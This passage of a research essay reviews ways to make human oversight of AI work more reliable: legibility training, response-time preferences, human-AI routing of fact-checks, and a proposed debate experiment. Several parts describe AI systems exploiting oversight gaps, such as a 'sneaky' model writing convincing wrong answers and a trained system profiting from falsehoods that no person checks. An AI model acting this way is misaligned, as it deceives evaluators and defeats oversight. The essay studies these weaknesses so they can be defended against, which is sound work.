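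Another design trains the AI system to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a "helpful" model to solve school mathematics problems correctly and in a way that a weaker model would accept. They also trained a "sneaky" version to write wrong solutions that the weaker model would accept, and retrained the weaker model to reject them. As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at judging the helpful version's solutions but less accurate at judging the sneaky version's, which they had not been trained to reject. An evaluator who doesn't know which kind of system wrote a solution therefore can't treat its clarity as a sign that it is right.

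A third design uses the time an evaluator takes as evidence of how strongly she prefers one answer. Shen Li and colleagues developed this in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), using a standard psychological model in which a person gathers evidence until she has enough to choose. If a choice of answer A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, then:

average choice ÷ average decision time = v/a

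Here v is the strength of her preference and a is how much evidence she requires before choosing. Decision time excludes the time spent reading the question and pressing a button. Suppose she always chooses A over B in one second, and always chooses C over D in four. Her choices are equally consistent for both pairs, but the formula implies that the first preference is four times as strong. In simulations using existing records of human choices, adding response times helped a program learn people's preferences faster.

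The method could mislead a developer when evaluators are saving effort, because it treats every quick approval as a strong preference. An evaluator may approve an answer quickly because it is plainly good or because she didn't check it. Training on response times would then give the largest rewards to the answers that evaluators examined least. Response times are safer to use for matters of taste than for claims that someone has to verify, unless the developer also records which evidence the evaluator opened.

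### Sending people the answers AI is unsure about

Developers can also save effort by using people only where they are most needed. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested this on the task of judging whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by the share of its verdicts that agreed.

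The AI fact-checker was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.1 percent for individual people and 80.6 percent for the most common verdict among several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or less, people were right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Using human verdicts for those sentences and AI verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

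A simple formula gives the gain:

gain = share sent to people × (human accuracy − AI accuracy on that share)

Here people judged 14.6 percent of the sentences and were 10.8 points more accurate on them, for an overall gain of 1.6 points. The researchers chose the 62 percent cut-off because it was among those that gave the best results on these same sentences, so the gain on new sentences might be smaller. The gain was still positive for a range of cut-offs.

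This arrangement also gives people a better reason to check. With the values from the earlier checking example (60 percent of errors found, 10 points for each), a check would earn an expected 0.7 points on an average sentence and 2.4 on one of the 280. An evaluator who wouldn't check the average sentence might well check these.

The drawback is that no person checks the verdicts the AI fact-checker is confident about. The published accuracies imply that it made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them in sentences it was confident about. If developers trained another system against this arrangement, that system would gain most from falsehoods that the fact-checker confidently accepts, because no person would see them. Developers could counter this by also sending people a random sample of the confident verdicts.

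Jain and colleagues then tested ten kinds of AI help for human raters. Showing the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made people rely too much on the AI. Showing only search results and quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When people had this help on the low-confidence sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent.

A model of effort could plausibly explain these results, since evidence alone saves the evaluator the work of searching but leaves her no verdict to copy. But the results would look the same if the AI's verdict biased how people read the evidence, so they don't show that effort was the cause.

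The benefit also faded as raters gained practice. Showing them evidence alone stopped helping, and help that pushed them toward a verdict became harmful. A design fitted to beginners could therefore be out of date after a few weeks of work, even if the AI system stays the same.

Later studies found smaller benefits from combining people and AI across a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a gain of only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9 percent of the items, which limited how much people could improve on the AI.

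In Shi and colleagues' study, using both people and AI could have improved accuracy more. On 12.7 percent of the 3,957 safety-related questions, a group of three unaided people was right and Claude Sonnet was wrong. Trusting the right one whenever they disagreed would have raised accuracy from the AI's 65.3 percent to 78.0 percent. But across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of human judgment, routing each question to either people or AI was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than using the better of the two for every question, even though the researchers used the test results to pick the best routing rule for each combination.

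Routing works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its mistakes. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right answer about 73 percent of the time and Gemini's about 68 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

One form of help showed raters up to three candidate answers in random order, without the AI's ranking. When the AI's top-ranked answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one 11 percent of the time on a set of questions about deceptive AI and 16 percent on a set about values. Picking at random, without reading the candidates, would have been right at least a third of the time, so saving effort can't be the whole explanation. The raters apparently read the wrong answers and found them more convincing.

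The other form of help divided each question into parts and was meant to leave the uncertain ones for people to answer. On questions about different cultures, the AI filled in 96 percent of the parts, and in 86.5 percent of sessions it left none blank. People therefore spent most of their time reviewing the AI's answers instead of supplying their own.

Developers also have to decide how to divide human judgments among different kinds of task. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, studied this for surveys in which AI predicts the answers and people supply real ones to correct the predictions. The best number of human answers for each question is proportional to:

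√(w·A/c)

Here w is the importance of the question, c is the price of a human answer, and A is how much human answers still vary after accounting for the AI's prediction. In a real survey of 68 questions, A ranged from 0.024 to 0.239. If every question had the same importance and price, the question with the highest A would need about three times as many human answers as the one with the lowest.

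Nobody knows A beforehand, so the method estimates it as answers come in. In simulations, it matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7 percent fewer human answers, but in the real survey it needed only up to 4.5 percent fewer. The method also treats the average human answer as the truth. This is reasonable for an opinion survey, but in oversight it would assign more people to questions where they disagree and fewer to questions where they all make the same mistake.

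### An experiment that would test the approach

None of these studies took all three steps that an experiment on oversight would need: fitting a resource-rational model to people judging AI work, deriving a protocol from it, and comparing that protocol with a standard one. *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (Wesslen, Markant and colleagues, 2020) proposed a similar programme of research for people reading charts but did not carry it out.

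In the first stage, researchers would fit the model. Evaluators would judge technical reports with known errors after reading a debate between two AI systems. As in the bus experiments, the researchers would vary the reward for a correct verdict independently of the effort of checking, for example by linking each claim to its source or making evaluators search for it. They would record what people opened, how long they read and when they stopped, and measure their trust in the AI and in their own checks. They would then freeze the model and publish its predictions.

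The second stage would randomly assign new evaluators to one of four protocols, with the same pay and total time for each:

- a standard debate of three rounds
- a debate improved by experienced designers using rules of thumb
- the best of several versions tested on people, using as many human judgments as the first stage did
- a protocol derived from the model.

The second and third groups are essential. In the basket game, a simple rule achieved more than half of the improvement over random selection, so beating a standard debate would not show that the model was needed.

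In the third stage, the debaters would train against each protocol, with the same number of attempts for each and real people's verdicts as the reward. Fresh evaluators would then judge the trained debaters. AI judges could not replace people in this stage. Cherep and colleagues found that some AI models scored about as well as people in the basket games but revealed different information and followed nudges much more often. An AI judge could likewise match people's accuracy but poorly predict what they would leave unread.

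The main outcome would be the share of faulty reports that evaluators approve. Researchers would also need to count the sound reports that evaluators reject, since a protocol that makes people reject everything would let no faulty reports through. Other important measures are the time per verdict, the accuracy of evaluators' confidence, and the difference between the model's predicted error rate and the actual one.

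Faulty reports should be rare in at least part of the experiment, because evaluators have good reason to check when half of the reports are faulty. This makes the experiment expensive, since it requires many more verdicts. Suppose a new protocol cuts the share of faulty reports that evaluators approve from 30 to 20 percent. An 80 percent chance of detecting that drop would take about 290 verdicts on faulty reports for each protocol. If one report in 20 is faulty, each protocol needs about 5,900 verdicts in total, nearly as many as Khan and colleagues collected in their whole project. If one in ten is faulty, it needs about 2,900, but evaluators might check more carefully than they would in real work.

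The result would count against modelling if, after the debaters had trained, the model-based protocol let through as many errors as the version chosen by testing. It would be worse if the model-based protocol let through fewer errors before training but more afterwards, because a developer who stopped at the second stage would have adopted it. The model's predictions also have to be more accurate than the simple forecast that people will miss errors as often as they did in the first stage. If the predictions are more accurate but the protocol is no better than the others, the model could still help developers notice when evaluators are about to stop checking.

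Supporters could blame any failure on the particular model used, so they should agree beforehand how many revised models they may test and what result would persuade them to stop.
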